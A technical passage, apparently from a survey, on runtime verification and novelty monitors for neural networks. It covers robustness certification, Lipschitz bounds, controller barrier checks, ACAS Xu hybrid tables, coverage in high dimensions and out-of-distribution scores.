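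## Regions that can be tested only by running a verifier

Some certified regions are defined only by a condition, unlike the sets in the previous section, which all had a stored description. For example, let R be the set of all inputs around which a network f is robust to radius r. The monitor has no bounds or centres to compare an input x with, so it must solve a new verification problem for each x, checking whether the ball of radius r around x contains a point that f assigns to a different class.

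R usually has too many pieces to store in advance. Most networks that researchers verify use ReLU neurons, which output max(0, s), where s is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus a constant. A neuron is active if s is positive and inactive otherwise. The network is linear on all inputs that share one pattern of active and inactive neurons, so the inputs of each class form a union of polytopes. A network with 100 neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰.

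### Why an exact answer can take so long

Deciding whether a region contains a counterexample is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues published this result in 2017 together with the verifier Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in the proof (*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, 2021).

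If we fix which ReLU neurons are active, the network and the conditions on its input and output become linear inequalities, and a linear programme can quickly determine whether any input satisfies them. The hard part is choosing which neurons to treat as active. If the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, the whole problem takes only polynomial time.

To show that the choice of pattern is hard in general, one can turn a logic puzzle into a network. Take the formula

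(X₀ or X₁) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃),

and ask whether some choice of true and false makes it true. The network has one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable, and 1 − xᵢ stands for "not Xᵢ". Building blocks from Sälzer and Lange then give a total score:

- Each of the three clauses contributes 1 − max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of its terms. This equals 1 if s is at least 1, and is smaller otherwise.
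- Each variable contributes max(0, ½ − xᵢ) + max(0, xᵢ − ½) − ½. This equals 0 if xᵢ is 0 or 1, and is negative in between.

The total reaches 3 only at inputs made of zeros and ones that solve the puzzle. The network outputs class A if the total is at least 3 and class B otherwise. At the centre, where every xᵢ is ½, the total is 1 and the class is B. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the centre contains every combination of zeros and ones, so the network is robust there exactly when the puzzle has no solution. This puzzle has the solution (0, 1, 1, 0), so the centre is not in R. A fast membership test for R would quickly decide whether any such puzzle has a solution, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

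The second building block replaces one in the original proof that was meant to accept only values near 0 and 1 but also accepted everything between them. An extended version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), shows that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights and biases take only three values.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) concludes that NP-completeness rules out complete verification in real time for networks of interesting size. NP-completeness concerns only the worst case as networks grow, and a particular network may be easy to verify. But a monitor has to return a result before a deadline for every input, and nobody can guarantee that a complete verifier will finish in time.

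### Using an incomplete verifier

An incomplete verifier is faster because it computes a set that encloses the network's possible outputs instead of the exact set. Suppose a network has one input x and computes max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x), and the required property is that the output exceeds 0.5. For x between 1 and 2, the output is exactly 1, so the property holds. A verifier that tracks only a range for each neuron computes that the first term lies between 2 and 3 and the second between 1 and 2. It therefore bounds the output between 0 and 2 and returns "unknown".

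Splitting the interval into four equal parts resolves the question, because the same calculation then shows that the output is at least 0.75 on each part. With n inputs, splitting every axis into four gives 4ⁿ parts, so the computation required grows quickly with n.

The monitor must reject any input for which the verifier returns "unknown". It then accepts only inputs proved to be in R, though it can raise false alarms by rejecting other inputs in R. The same rule lets an engineer put a time limit on a complete verifier and reject any input it doesn't decide in time. If the monitor accepted undecided inputs, it would have no guarantee that any of them were in R.

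### An early experiment with runtime robustness checks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, tested whether running a verifier on each input could catch a classifier's errors. They used binary search to find the largest ℓ∞ radius at which the verifier ERAN could still prove robustness, and expected misclassified images to have smaller radii than correctly classified ones.

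The first network tested had 100 neurons and classified MNIST digits with 95.82% accuracy. ERAN's complete mode took 11 seconds per call on average, and the search for a radius needed about nine calls per image, or more than a minute and a half. The incomplete mode took less than a second per call. When it found a nonzero radius, that radius was between 44% and 100% of the exact one.

For a larger convolutional network with 98.62% accuracy, the verifier's complete mode could not find the exact radii after several days. Liu and colleagues used the incomplete mode and rejected every image with a certified radius below 0.01. In samples of 100 images from each group, this rejected 75% of the misclassified ordinary images, at least 95% of the images from each of four adversarial attacks, and 3% of the correctly classified images. A fixed threshold requires only one verifier call per image, but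 each call took about 0.23 seconds, which is still too slow for a camera that takes 30 images per second.

If these rates held for all 10,000 MNIST test images, the monitor would reject about 104 of the 138 wrong answers and about 296 correct ones. The error rate among accepted images would fall from 1.38% to about 0.36%, but nearly three in four rejections would be false alarms.

The method worked less well on CIFAR-10 photographs, which the network classified with only 73.66% accuracy. For one attack, the adversarial images had the same average certified radius as correctly classified images.

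Liu and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.01 by looking at the radii of correctly and incorrectly classified test images. The verifier proves that the class stays the same within 0.01 of an accepted image, but the claim that accepted images are usually classified correctly is statistical. A quarter of the misclassified images passed the test. Although the monitor's score is a proved quantity, its error rates are estimated from data, like those of other fitted scores. They can change if the images change or if an attacker searches for misclassified images with large radii. The researchers raised the possibility of such an attack and expected these images to be hard to find, but did not try it.

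### A faster test based on a Lipschitz constant

A bound on how quickly the network's scores can change makes a much cheaper robustness test possible. Let j be the predicted class at x, and let mᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x) − fᵢ(x) be its margin over another class i. Suppose a number Lᵢ, called a Lipschitz constant of the margin, satisfies

|mᵢ(x) − mᵢ(x′)| ≤ Lᵢ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

For any x′ within distance r of x, the margin can then fall by at most Lᵢr, so mᵢ(x′) ≥ mᵢ(x) − Lᵢr. If

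mᵢ(x) > Lᵢr for every class i other than j,

all the margins stay positive throughout the ball, and the class cannot change. The monitor gets the margins by running the network once, which the system does anyway, and then needs only one comparison per class. The inputs that pass form a subset of R without a stored description, yet the test for this subset is exact and fast.

An engineer can bound Lᵢ once, after training. Multiplying two inputs by a matrix W scales the distance between them by at most the largest singular value of W, and a ReLU never increases a distance. We therefore get an ℓ2 bound by multiplying together the largest singular values of the hidden layers' matrices and the length of the difference between rows j and i of the last matrix.

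For an ordinary network this bound is uselessly large. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, report an upper bound of about 10⁷ for a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier. At their test radius of 36/255, or 0.14, a constant of that size would require a margin of more than a million. They reduced the bound to 15.8 by including the test in training, which brings the required margin down to about 2.2. Their network has an extra output that represents "not certified", with the score

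max over i ≠ j of fᵢ(x) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)r,

where Kᵢ bounds how fast the score of class i can change. If this exceeds the score of the predicted class, the network abstains. Since "not certified" is never the right label for a training image, ordinary training pushes the network towards correct answers with large margins and small constants.

Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took 0.4 seconds with this network. Randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote, took more than ten hours and gives only a probabilistic guarantee. *Lipschitz Thinking* and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still treat smoothing as a main alternative, and the second paper describes the two approaches as the strongest for ℓ2 changes.

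Certified networks are less accurate than normally trained ones. On CIFAR-10, the certified network classified 77.0% of the test images correctly, against 85.7% for a normally trained one. Larger networks have since narrowed this gap. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the best results so far, using networks with up to two billion parameters whose layers never increase distances. In the table, "certified" is the share of test images that a network both classifies correctly and certifies at the given ℓ2 radius.

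| Data set and radius | Leino and colleagues: accuracy / certified | Hu and colleagues: accuracy / certified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 77.0% / 58.4% | 92.7% / 81.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 35.5% / 22.4% | 45.5% / 35.0% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | not tested | 57.0% / 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | not tested | 41.0% / 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues also trained their CIFAR-10 network on artificially generated images. At radius 1 on ImageNet, the best earlier result in their comparison was 14.2%. At 36/255 the gain was much smaller, because an earlier network trained with generated images had already reached 40.7%. Both radii are tiny for photographs. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by one 8-bit step moves it a distance of 1.5, which is outside either ball.

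The test is also only as reliable as the code that computes the constant. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found exploitable errors in the program that Leino and colleagues had published. They repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of a normally trained digit classifier while doubling those of the next, which hardly affects the true constants. The program eventually computed constants that were far too small and reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and robust to radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

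A second error made the program certify any input whose class scores were all equal, although such an input lies on the boundary between classes. Power iteration, the usual way of estimating singular values, is also a problem because it approaches the true value from below and does not guarantee an upper bound. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in the verification language Dafny, which checked a proof that the replacement certifies only robust outputs. The proof does not cover rounding inside the network.

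### Verifying what a controller may do next

For a controller, the monitor can check a safety certificate over the states the system could reach next, as in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*. The certificate there is a barrier function B, a neural network that assigns a number to each state. B must be at least zero on all initial states and negative on all unsafe ones, and the system must never move from a state with B ≥ 0 to one with B < 0. If these conditions hold everywhere, a system that starts in an initial state never reaches an unsafe one.

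Checking them everywhere is expensive, and most of the work concerns states the system will never visit. With 100 grid points per axis, a six-dimensional state space has 10¹² points, while a path through it may need only about 100. The monitor does not know the exact path, so it encloses all possible paths over a chosen time in a cone. It then proceeds as follows:

1. If the cone contains no unsafe state, the monitor lets the system continue.
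2. Otherwise, it searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where B = 0.
3. B is linear on all states that share that point's pattern of active neurons. The monitor checks the barrier conditions there by solving linear inequalities.
4. It repeats the check on neighbouring pieces, whose patterns differ by one neuron, as long as they intersect the cone. If a check fails, it triggers the fallback.

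The system keeps moving while the verifier runs. If the fallback needs h seconds of warning and the monitor observes the system every ε seconds, each check has to cover the next h + 2ε seconds and finish within ε. One ε allows for the delay before the result arrives, and the other for the wait until the next result.

The researchers simulated a satellite approaching another in orbit, with three position and three velocity variables. A conventional verifier took 50 seconds to prove the conditions for a barrier network with two hidden layers of eight neurons, and 253 seconds for one with four layers. It timed out after two hours on a network with eight layers of 16 neurons. The controller acted every 100 milliseconds, and the monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it checked 200 steps (20 seconds) ahead. The monitor found violations for the eight-layer network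 in 5 of 323 simulated runs when it checked 40 steps ahead, and in 164 when it checked 200 steps ahead.

The averages are encouraging, but the guarantee requires every check to finish on time. The researchers note that checks can take longer near the boundary of the certified region, where the cone may intersect many pieces. The fallback may also have too little time to act there.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, verified the neural controller itself while a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, drove among obstacles absent from its training. Every 0.2 seconds, the tool POLAR-Express used polynomials to enclose the positions the robot could reach under the neural controller. If the enclosure touched an obstacle, a simpler backup controller steered around it, and the neural controller took over again once its predicted path was clear. With a horizon of ten steps, average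 computing times met the deadline only for polynomials up to degree 3. Extending the horizon to 30 steps made checks less frequent and increased the backup controller's share of the driving time from 27% to 32%, partly because the enclosure became looser. The researchers assumed the backup controller was safe without verifying it.

### Stable answers and correct answers

A network can be robust around an input that it misclassifies, so passing a robustness test does not show that an answer is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness at runtime would require knowing the true answer, which the network is there to supply. The certified percentages in the table exclude wrong answers, which is possible only because the test images have labels. A monitor in operation has no labels and would accept any wrong answer with a large enough margin.

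A region verified in advance can carry a human label. Suppose a person has labelled a training image z as a stop sign, and a verifier has proved that the network outputs "stop sign" everywhere in the ball of radius r around z. If a new image x lies in that ball, the network will classify it as a stop sign, which is correct as long as every image in the ball shows one. A robustness proof around x can support the same conclusion if the monitor finds z within distance r of x, since the network must then give x and z the same class. But finding z requires searching stored examples, as in the explicit test for a union of balls.

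What a proof establishes depends on the property it checks, whether the verifier runs in advance or at runtime. A proof that compares the network only with itself does not show that its labels are correct, even if it is completed in advance. A runtime proof that the Turtlebot will not hit an obstacle directly establishes the safety property over the time horizon checked, provided the robot's sensors and the model of its motion are accurate.

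## How much of the operating range certified sets cover

Even an exact membership test that takes microseconds is nearly useless if the certified set contains few of the inputs the network receives. If it contains one in a thousand, the fallback has to handle the other 999. Achievable coverage depends mainly on the number of input variables. Researchers have proved properties over most of the input range for networks with three to five input variables, but for image networks, sets verified in advance contain hardly any of the images that arrive later.

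### ACAS Xu and its lookup tables

ACAS Xu is a system that keeps uncrewed aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The choice depends on the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Engineers computed the expected cost of every advisory in advance for a grid of states and stored the results in lookup tables.

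These tables take up several gigabytes, while the recent flight computers mentioned in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) have 512 megabytes of memory. According to *Reluplex* (2017), 45 small networks can do the same job in less than 3 megabytes, but they only approximate the tables. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) therefore presents a hybrid that uses a network only where it provably agrees with the table.

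The grid values of the table divide the input space into boxes. For each box, a verifier checks whether

advisories the network can give in the box ⊆ advisories the table gives for the box.

Suppose the table has "weak left" at six of the eight corners of a three-dimensional box and "clear of conflict" at the other two. The network may then output either advisory anywhere in the box, but the box fails if the network outputs "strong left" at even one point. In 87% of the boxes, the table allows only one advisory, so the network must output that advisory throughout the box to pass.

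Damour and colleagues first ran DeepPoly, an incomplete verifier, on all 304,000 boxes, which took about 15 minutes per network design. They then ran the complete verifiers Reluplex and Planet on the boxes DeepPoly left undecided, which took between 48 and 63 hours. Most of these boxes were in areas where ACAS Xu orders an avoidance manoeuvre.

At runtime, a check module looks up whether the current state lies in a failed box. If it does, the system uses the table. Otherwise, it uses the network, so the computer only has to store the part of the table that covers failed boxes.

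The 304,000 boxes have three dimensions because the researchers fixed the time to loss of vertical separation at zero and the speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second. They argue, reasonably though without proof, that these speeds are the worst case most of the time, since the table's decisions are similar for slower aircraft. The verified boxes form a thin slice through the five-dimensional input space, so a strict membership test would reject an aircraft flying at 437 feet per second.

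Letting both speeds vary multiplies the number of boxes by 121, to 36.8 million, because the grid has 11 intervals for each speed. Slides from the Toulouse research institute ANITI, ANITI's *CertifAI* (2023), give results for the original networks and three alternatives:

| Network, as labelled in the slides | 304,000 boxes, fixed speeds | 36.8 million boxes, all speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex (original) | 84% proved in 5 days | more than a year |
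| Adversarial | 94% proved in 17 hours | 93.4% proved in 29 days |
| Corner | 90% proved in 32 hours | more than a month |
| deellip | 92% proved in 26 minutes | 92.9% proved in 3 days |

The last label is the name of a software library for training networks with small Lipschitz constants, which would explain the short verification times. The choice of network thus affected the time far more than the share of boxes proved. Verification over the full range of speeds was feasible for two of the four networks and covered about 93% of the boxes.

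### Storing the boxes that failed

When most boxes pass, storing only the ones that failed takes less memory. Each three-dimensional box in the list takes 24 bytes, four for each coordinate of its lower and upper corners. Damour and colleagues report 974 kilobytes for the original networks, which corresponds to about 40,600 failed boxes, or 13% of the total.

For two networks they trained themselves, they report only 4.1 and 4.0 kilobytes, or about 170 boxes each. These two figures are hard to interpret. Christensen and colleagues cite 162 and 39 kilobytes from the same study, or about 6,750 and 1,600 boxes, and every network in ANITI's slides failed on at least 17,000. The safest reading is that between a few per cent and a sixth of the boxes fail, depending on the network.

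Because the boxes form a grid, the computer can store one bit per box, set to 1 if the box failed, instead of a list of failed boxes. For 304,000 boxes, this bitmap takes 38 kilobytes however many fail, less than the list needs once about 1,600 have failed. In five dimensions, ANITI's best network left 2.4 million boxes unproved, which would take 97 megabytes as a list with 40 bytes per box but 4.6 megabytes as a bitmap. Both formats need extra space for the advisories the system uses in the failed boxes.

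If a monitor stores a list of failed boxes instead of certified ones, a missing entry makes it accept inputs in that box without a proof, whereas a missing certified box causes false alarms. The monitor would also accept inputs outside the grid, because they match no failed box, so it has to check each input against the grid's outer limits too. To allow for rounding, an engineer has to enlarge failed boxes, where they would shrink certified ones.

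### Share of boxes and share of inputs

The share of flight time a network controls depends on where the aircraft flies, so a network that passes in 93% of the boxes does not necessarily control the aircraft 93% of the time. When the intruder is more than 10,000 feet away, 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict", and a network can easily learn such a uniform region. When the intruder is within 5,000 feet, only 15% are "clear of conflict", and most of the rest are strong left or right turns.

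In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared the output of five of the original networks with the table. The networks gave the table's advisory in 92% to 99% of the "clear of conflict" states but in only 57% to 70% of the states that need a manoeuvre. An aircraft with no traffic nearby would therefore almost always be in the certified region, while one about to collide would often be outside it.

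This is acceptable for the hybrid because its fallback is the table the network imitates, so low coverage only increases memory use. The same distribution of failures would be much worse for a car whose fallback is to brake hard or wake the driver, because its monitor would reject inputs mostly in situations where that fallback is dangerous.

### Checking grid points only

Christensen and colleagues simplified the design by checking single points instead of running a verifier. They tested HCAS and VCAS, two open-source systems modelled on early prototypes of the horizontal and vertical logic. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored the points where the output differed from the table. The networks matched the table on 99.65% of the 2.2 million HCAS points and 97.77% of the 36.5 million VCAS points.

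Checking only the grid points suffices here because the system first rounds each state to the nearest grid point, so the network never receives any other input. Without rounding, such a check would not normally cover the space between the points. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) applied this idea to networks trained on HCAS tables. Once the inputs are rounded, verification only requires running the network on finitely many inputs, whatever its architecture. The disadvantage is that the whole cell around a grid point gets the same advisory, whereas the original tables interpolate costs between points. Proofs that cover whole boxes, as in Damour and colleagues' design, avoid this rounding.

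The resulting hybrid systems respond in less than 50 microseconds on a desktop processor. They take 4.76 mebibytes for HCAS and 222.83 for VCAS. A plain table would be smaller, because a system that rounds its inputs needs only the best advisory at each grid point. At one byte per point, the table would take 2.1 mebibytes for HCAS and 34.8 for VCAS. Christensen and colleagues instead compare the hybrid systems with a table-based ACAS X, which takes at least 4 gibibytes, but that table belongs to a larger system and stores a score for every advisory.

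The researchers estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS hybrid to about 20 mebibytes. A plain table with four bits per advisory would take slightly less, 17.4 mebibytes, so the network saves no memory at this grid size. It might save memory on the full operating range, but the researchers have not built that system. They estimate that it would have 1.2 billion states per subsystem in the horizontal case.

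Boniol and colleagues store the table as binary decision diagrams instead of using the network. They describe each state with 30 bits, and a program checks one bit after another until it reaches the advisory. Each diagram stores identical branches only once, and there are many of these because neighbouring states often have the same advisory. The order of the bits also greatly affects the diagrams' size, and a better order reduced one set from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. The diagrams match the table's advisory at every grid point, with no failed boxes to store.

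Researchers could use certified sets to check nearly the whole input range of ACAS Xu because a table of correct answers already existed and the grid was small enough to enumerate. The same two conditions make it possible to compress the table exactly. Neither condition holds for a network that recognises objects in photographs.

### Agreement with the table and avoiding collisions

Even complete agreement with the table would prove only that the network is as good as the table. A collision depends on a long sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft respond to them. Suppose the boxes along a flight path allow both "strong left" and "strong right" because the table's advisory changes there. A network that alternated between the two every second would pass the check in every box, but the aircraft would fly roughly straight ahead.

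Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the original networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They assumed conditions that made the task easy for the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed.

Their method works backwards from a collision, which they define as a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation:

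1. Divide all collision states into small sets.
2. For each set, compute the states one second earlier from which some advisory leads into it.
3. Round these states to a grid and run the networks on them. Keep the states in which the networks would actually have given that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states remain or the distance exceeds 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active.

If no chain reaches that distance, the system with rounded states is safe. If one does, the researchers refine the grid until they either prove safety or find a collision that also happens without rounding. They found such collisions, but with stricter limits on the controlled aircraft's speed, they could prove that the rounded system was safe.

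These results concern the original networks without a table to fall back on, so they do not show that the hybrid is unsafe. They illustrate why the certified property matters as much as the size of the set. A monitor for Damour and colleagues' boxes can guarantee an advisory that the table allows. Guaranteeing that the aircraft stay apart requires a further proof about the table and the motion of both aircraft. That proof must cover every advisory the network may choose in boxes where more than one is permitted.

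### Volume in high dimensions

Images have too many dimensions for a grid of boxes to be practical. Even a CIFAR-10 image, with only 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, has n = 3,072 values, so splitting each axis in two would give about 10⁹²⁵ boxes.

Norm balls around selected inputs fare no better if one measures them by volume. Scale every input to run from 0 to 1, so that the full range is a cube with volume 1. An ℓ∞ ball of radius r is a smaller cube with sides of length 2r, and its volume is (2r)ⁿ as long as it does not stick out of the range. With r = 0.1 and five inputs, this is

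0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

so it takes at least 3,125 balls to fill the range. That is entirely practical. For CIFAR-10 images and r = 8/255, a radius that researchers often use for such images, it is

(16/255)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴.

One ball around each of the 50,000 training images raises the total to at most about 10⁻³⁶⁸⁹.

Numbers like these are a poor measure of coverage, though, because volume treats all points of the cube as equally likely, and almost all of them look like television static. A camera never produces most of these images, so the certified set doesn't need to include them. If a camera on an assembly line photographed the same part under the same light all day, a few tiny balls might contain nearly all of its images.

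Even then, a new input can fall outside the ball because it has so many dimensions. Suppose a camera photographs a scene that never changes, and random noise with a standard deviation of two grey levels (on the usual scale of 0 to 255) affects each value independently. If the ball is centred on the noise-free image and its radius is again 8/255, a new photograph lies in the ball only if no value is off by more than eight levels. The probability that a single value exceeds this limit is about 0.00002. All 3,072 values of a CIFAR-sized image stay within the limit 94% of the time, but all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image do so only 4% of the time.

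The certified ℓ2 radii in the previous section are even smaller in practice, since brightening every value by one grey level moves an image outside the ball. A photograph with the noise described above would almost certainly fall outside it too.

### How far test images are from training images

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured ℓ∞ distances between images with different labels to see whether a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. In CIFAR-10, the closest test and training images with different labels were 0.220 apart, about seven times 8/255. Balls of radius 8/255 around images of different classes therefore do not overlap, which suggests that such a classifier is possible.

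Coverage depends on the distance to the nearest training image of any class, which can be smaller than the distance to the nearest one of a different class. The 0.220 separation between classes still gives a lower bound on how many test images the certified balls leave out. The notes for Stanford's computer-vision course CS231n report that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image, measured by ℓ2 distance between pixels, is right for 35.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images. For the other 64.6%, the nearest training image has the wrong label and is therefore at least 0.220 away in the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 distance between two images is never smaller than their ℓ∞ distance, so every training image is at least 0.220 away from these test images in ℓ2.

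Even if a verifier certified a ball of radius 36/255 (about 0.141) around each of the 50,000 training images, at least 64.6% of the test images would lie outside every ball. The true share is probably much closer to 100%, because a very small change to an image is enough to leave a ball.

This is consistent with the 81.7% of CIFAR-10 test images that Hu and colleagues certified at the same radius, because their test puts a new ball around each arriving image. In operation, it therefore guarantees only a stable answer. A monitor that accepts an image only if a person has confirmed the label of a nearby one will accept very few.

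Certifying a larger shape, the convex hull of the training set, would hardly help, even though the hull contains every weighted average of training images and so fills the gaps between them. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) found that the share of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images inside the hull fell towards zero as they used more of each image's pixels.

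A point lies outside the convex hull of the training data if even one weighted sum of its coordinates is larger than for every training point. In one dimension this is rare. If 50,000 training values and one new value come from the same distribution, the probability that the new one is the largest or smallest is only 2 in 50,001. In 3,072 dimensions there are infinitely many weighted sums, such as the brightness of the left half of an image minus that of the right, and for a new image at least one of them is nearly always larger than for every training image. For points spread evenly in an n-dimensional ball, the number of training points needed to give a new point a reasonable chance of falling inside the hull grows roughly like 2 to the power n/2, which is about 10¹⁵ for n = 100.

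Certifying the hull would also be the wrong goal for a classifier, because the hull contains images with no correct label, such as the average of a photograph of a cat and one of a lorry. A bigger region helps only if the required property makes sense throughout it. This is one reason to build regions from the neurons of an inner layer instead, where there are fewer dimensions and images of the same class may lie closer together.

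### Certified sets for text

For text, researchers usually define a set by the changes they allow to a given example. A substitution set lists the permitted replacements for each word, and a new text belongs to it if it has the same number of words and each word is on the list for its position. An edit-distance set contains every text reachable with at most k insertions, deletions or replacements of single characters. Both membership tests are exact and fast. The first takes one lookup per word, and the second uses a standard table-filling algorithm to compute the edit distance in time proportional to the product of the two texts' lengths. The sets can be enormous, since a text of 100 words with five choices for each has about 10⁷⁰ variants, but if a user asks the same question with a different sentence structure, the new text will still fall outside the set.

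Proofs for edit distance are also limited to very small changes. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, trained convolutional networks to sort news items by topic and bounded how much one edit can change the output. They certified correct answers for 38.8% of the test items at a distance of one edit and 13.9% at two. Like the image results, these percentages are shares of texts around which the answer is stable, and they do not measure how many new texts lie near a stored example. Both certification and coverage are harder for a language model that answers free-form questions, because its output is not one of a few labels and most new prompts differ from any stored one by far more than two characters. Stored sets are more promising for a narrow interface, such as a machine that accepts a few dozen typed commands and must tolerate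 occasional typing errors.

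## How statistical novelty scores are computed and thresholded

A monitor can compute a novelty score for any input, including the many images and texts that lie far from every stored certified set. Below, S(x) is the score of an input x, and τ is the threshold. Higher scores mean more novel inputs, though some papers use the opposite convention. Researchers have proposed dozens of scores, many of them variants of the five described here.

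### Scores from the network's outputs

A classifier computes a number fᵢ(x), called a logit, for each class i. The softmax function turns the m logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / (exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(fₘ(x))).

The simplest novelty score is 1 minus the maximum softmax probability, which is the largest of the network's m softmax outputs. This score requires no fitting beyond the network's own training, and at runtime the monitor computes only m exponentials.

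A softmax probability of 0.95 does not mean the network is right 95% of the time. Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST digits and ran it on 10,000 images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). For about 4,000 of them, the classifier gave some digit a probability between 0.95 and 1, so a monitor that rejected only values below 0.95 would have accepted those images as digits.

The structure of ReLU networks helps explain such overconfidence. If an input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, it eventually enters a region where the network is linear, and each logit then changes at a constant rate. If one logit grows faster than the others, its softmax value approaches 1, however far the input is from the training data. Pixel values are bounded, so images cannot move away forever. Still, the maximum softmax probability depends only on how far the largest logit is ahead of the others,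 so it does not measure distance from the training data.

Cheng and colleagues also divided all logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. With a temperature of 3 and a cutoff of 0.6, the monitor rejected many of the clothing images and still accepted most digits. They could check this setting against the clothing images, but an engineer cannot check a setting against novel inputs that nobody anticipated.

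The energy score uses the size of the logits as well as the differences between them:

S(x) = −T · log(exp(f₁(x)/T) + … + exp(fₘ(x)/T)),

where T is again a temperature. The logits (10, 5, 5) and (5, 0, 0) both give a maximum softmax probability of 0.987. At T = 1, however, their energies are −10.0 and −5.0, so the second input counts as more novel. The underlying assumption is that an unfamiliar input provides weak evidence for every class. Some classes have larger logits than others even on ordinary images, so Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, first subtract each class's average logit on held-out images. Energy is not a distance from the training data either.

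### Distances in a feature layer

Let h(x) be the vector of neuron values in a feature layer, often the last layer before the logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far h(x) is from the average training features, relative to how much the features vary in that direction. The engineer computes the mean μ_c of the training features for each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how much each neuron varies and how neurons vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

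S(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

If the data have no class labels, the engineer can use a single mean and covariance matrix for all of them.

Suppose that there is one class and two neurons, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is 0.9, so they are usually high together or low together. For neuron values (a, b), the formula becomes

S = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19.

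The score is 2.4 at (1.5, 1.5) and 45 at (1.5, −1.5). Each neuron is 1.5 standard deviations from its mean in both cases, so checking each neuron separately would not distinguish the two inputs. If the features are normally distributed, 95% of pairs score below 5.99, and only about one in six billion scores as high as 45. A monitor with a threshold of 5.99 accepts the first input and rejects the second.

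This monitor's acceptance region is an ellipsoid in the feature layer, with P = Σ⁻¹/τ in the earlier formula, or a union of ellipsoids if there are several classes. The region is explicit but not certified.

The nearest-neighbour score requires no assumption about the shape of the data. The monitor stores the feature vectors of the training inputs and computes

S(x) = ‖h(x) − h₍ₖ₎‖,

where h₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest stored vector to h(x). This is literally a distance from the training data, although it compares features and not raw inputs. If the training features form a ring, the empty centre of the ring gets a high nearest-neighbour score but the lowest possible Mahalanobis score, because the mean lies there. With k = 1, the monitor accepts a union of balls around the training features. A larger k prevents one stray training example from making everything near it acceptable.

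### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model trained on the same data can assign a probability density p(x) to each input. The novelty score S(x) = −log p(x) is high when that density is low. This score can fail badly on images. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists results for a diffusion model, a type of network that learns to remove noise from images, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar data and pictures of house numbers as the novel data. A random house number had a higher novelty score than a random CIFAR-10 photograph only 9.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

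The usual explanation is that data rarely lie where the density is highest. For example, a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the origin, about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density at a typical sample. Yet samples almost never fall near the origin, because the region around it has so little volume. Almost all of them lie in a thin shell about 55 units away, called the typical set. A monitor that rejected only low-density inputs would accept the origin and score it as the least novel input.

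Barkley and colleagues' own detector, ReSCOPED, looks for atypical points instead. It uses the ratio

T(x) = ‖s(x)‖² / κ(x),

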